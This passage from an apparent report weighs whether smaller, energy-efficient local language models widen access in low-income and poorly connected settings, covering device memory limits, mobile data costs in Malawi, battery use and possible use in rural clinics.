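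For people with their own machines, lower electricity bills do very little to widen access, because the bills are already tiny. Smaller and better models that fit on cheaper devices do more. Many of the changes that shrink a model also save energy. In *Intelligence per Watt*, for example, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cut energy use to about a third. But the lower memory requirement is what lets someone buy a cheaper device. So far, running a useful model comfortably takes at least a mid-range laptop or an expensive phone. A $60 phone usually has too little memory to hold even a 2-gigabyte model alongside its other software.

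### Places with poor connections

A local model seems most useful where the internet is slow, expensive or absent, but it doesn't save much mobile data. At the African average price, downloading a 2-gigabyte model would cost about $5 in a country as poor as Malawi. The same data would be enough for about 40,000 short answers from an online chatbot, which would last more than five years at 20 a day. Running a model locally doesn't save battery power either. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that polishing a text with a model on the phone took at least 1.38 times as much power as sending the job to the cloud.

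A local model works without a signal, and people can copy it from phone to phone on a memory card. A rural clinic could use one to look up advice during an outage, and patients' records would never leave the building. But a 4-billion-parameter model may not be good enough for a nurse to rely on, particularly in a language such as Chichewa. None of these studies followed nurses, pupils or farmers who used a local model in their work. Cao and colleagues' cluster served real requests for a year, but they reported its speed, costs and failures, not whether it helped its users.

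Energy efficiency could make a practical difference in a clinic without mains electricity. At 3 joules per token, a laptop with a 50-watt-hour battery could generate about 150 answers of 400 tokens on one charge. Halving the energy per token would raise that to about 300. If the clinic charges its laptop from a small solar panel, the extra 150 answers are worth much more than the cent or so that the electricity would cost from the grid.
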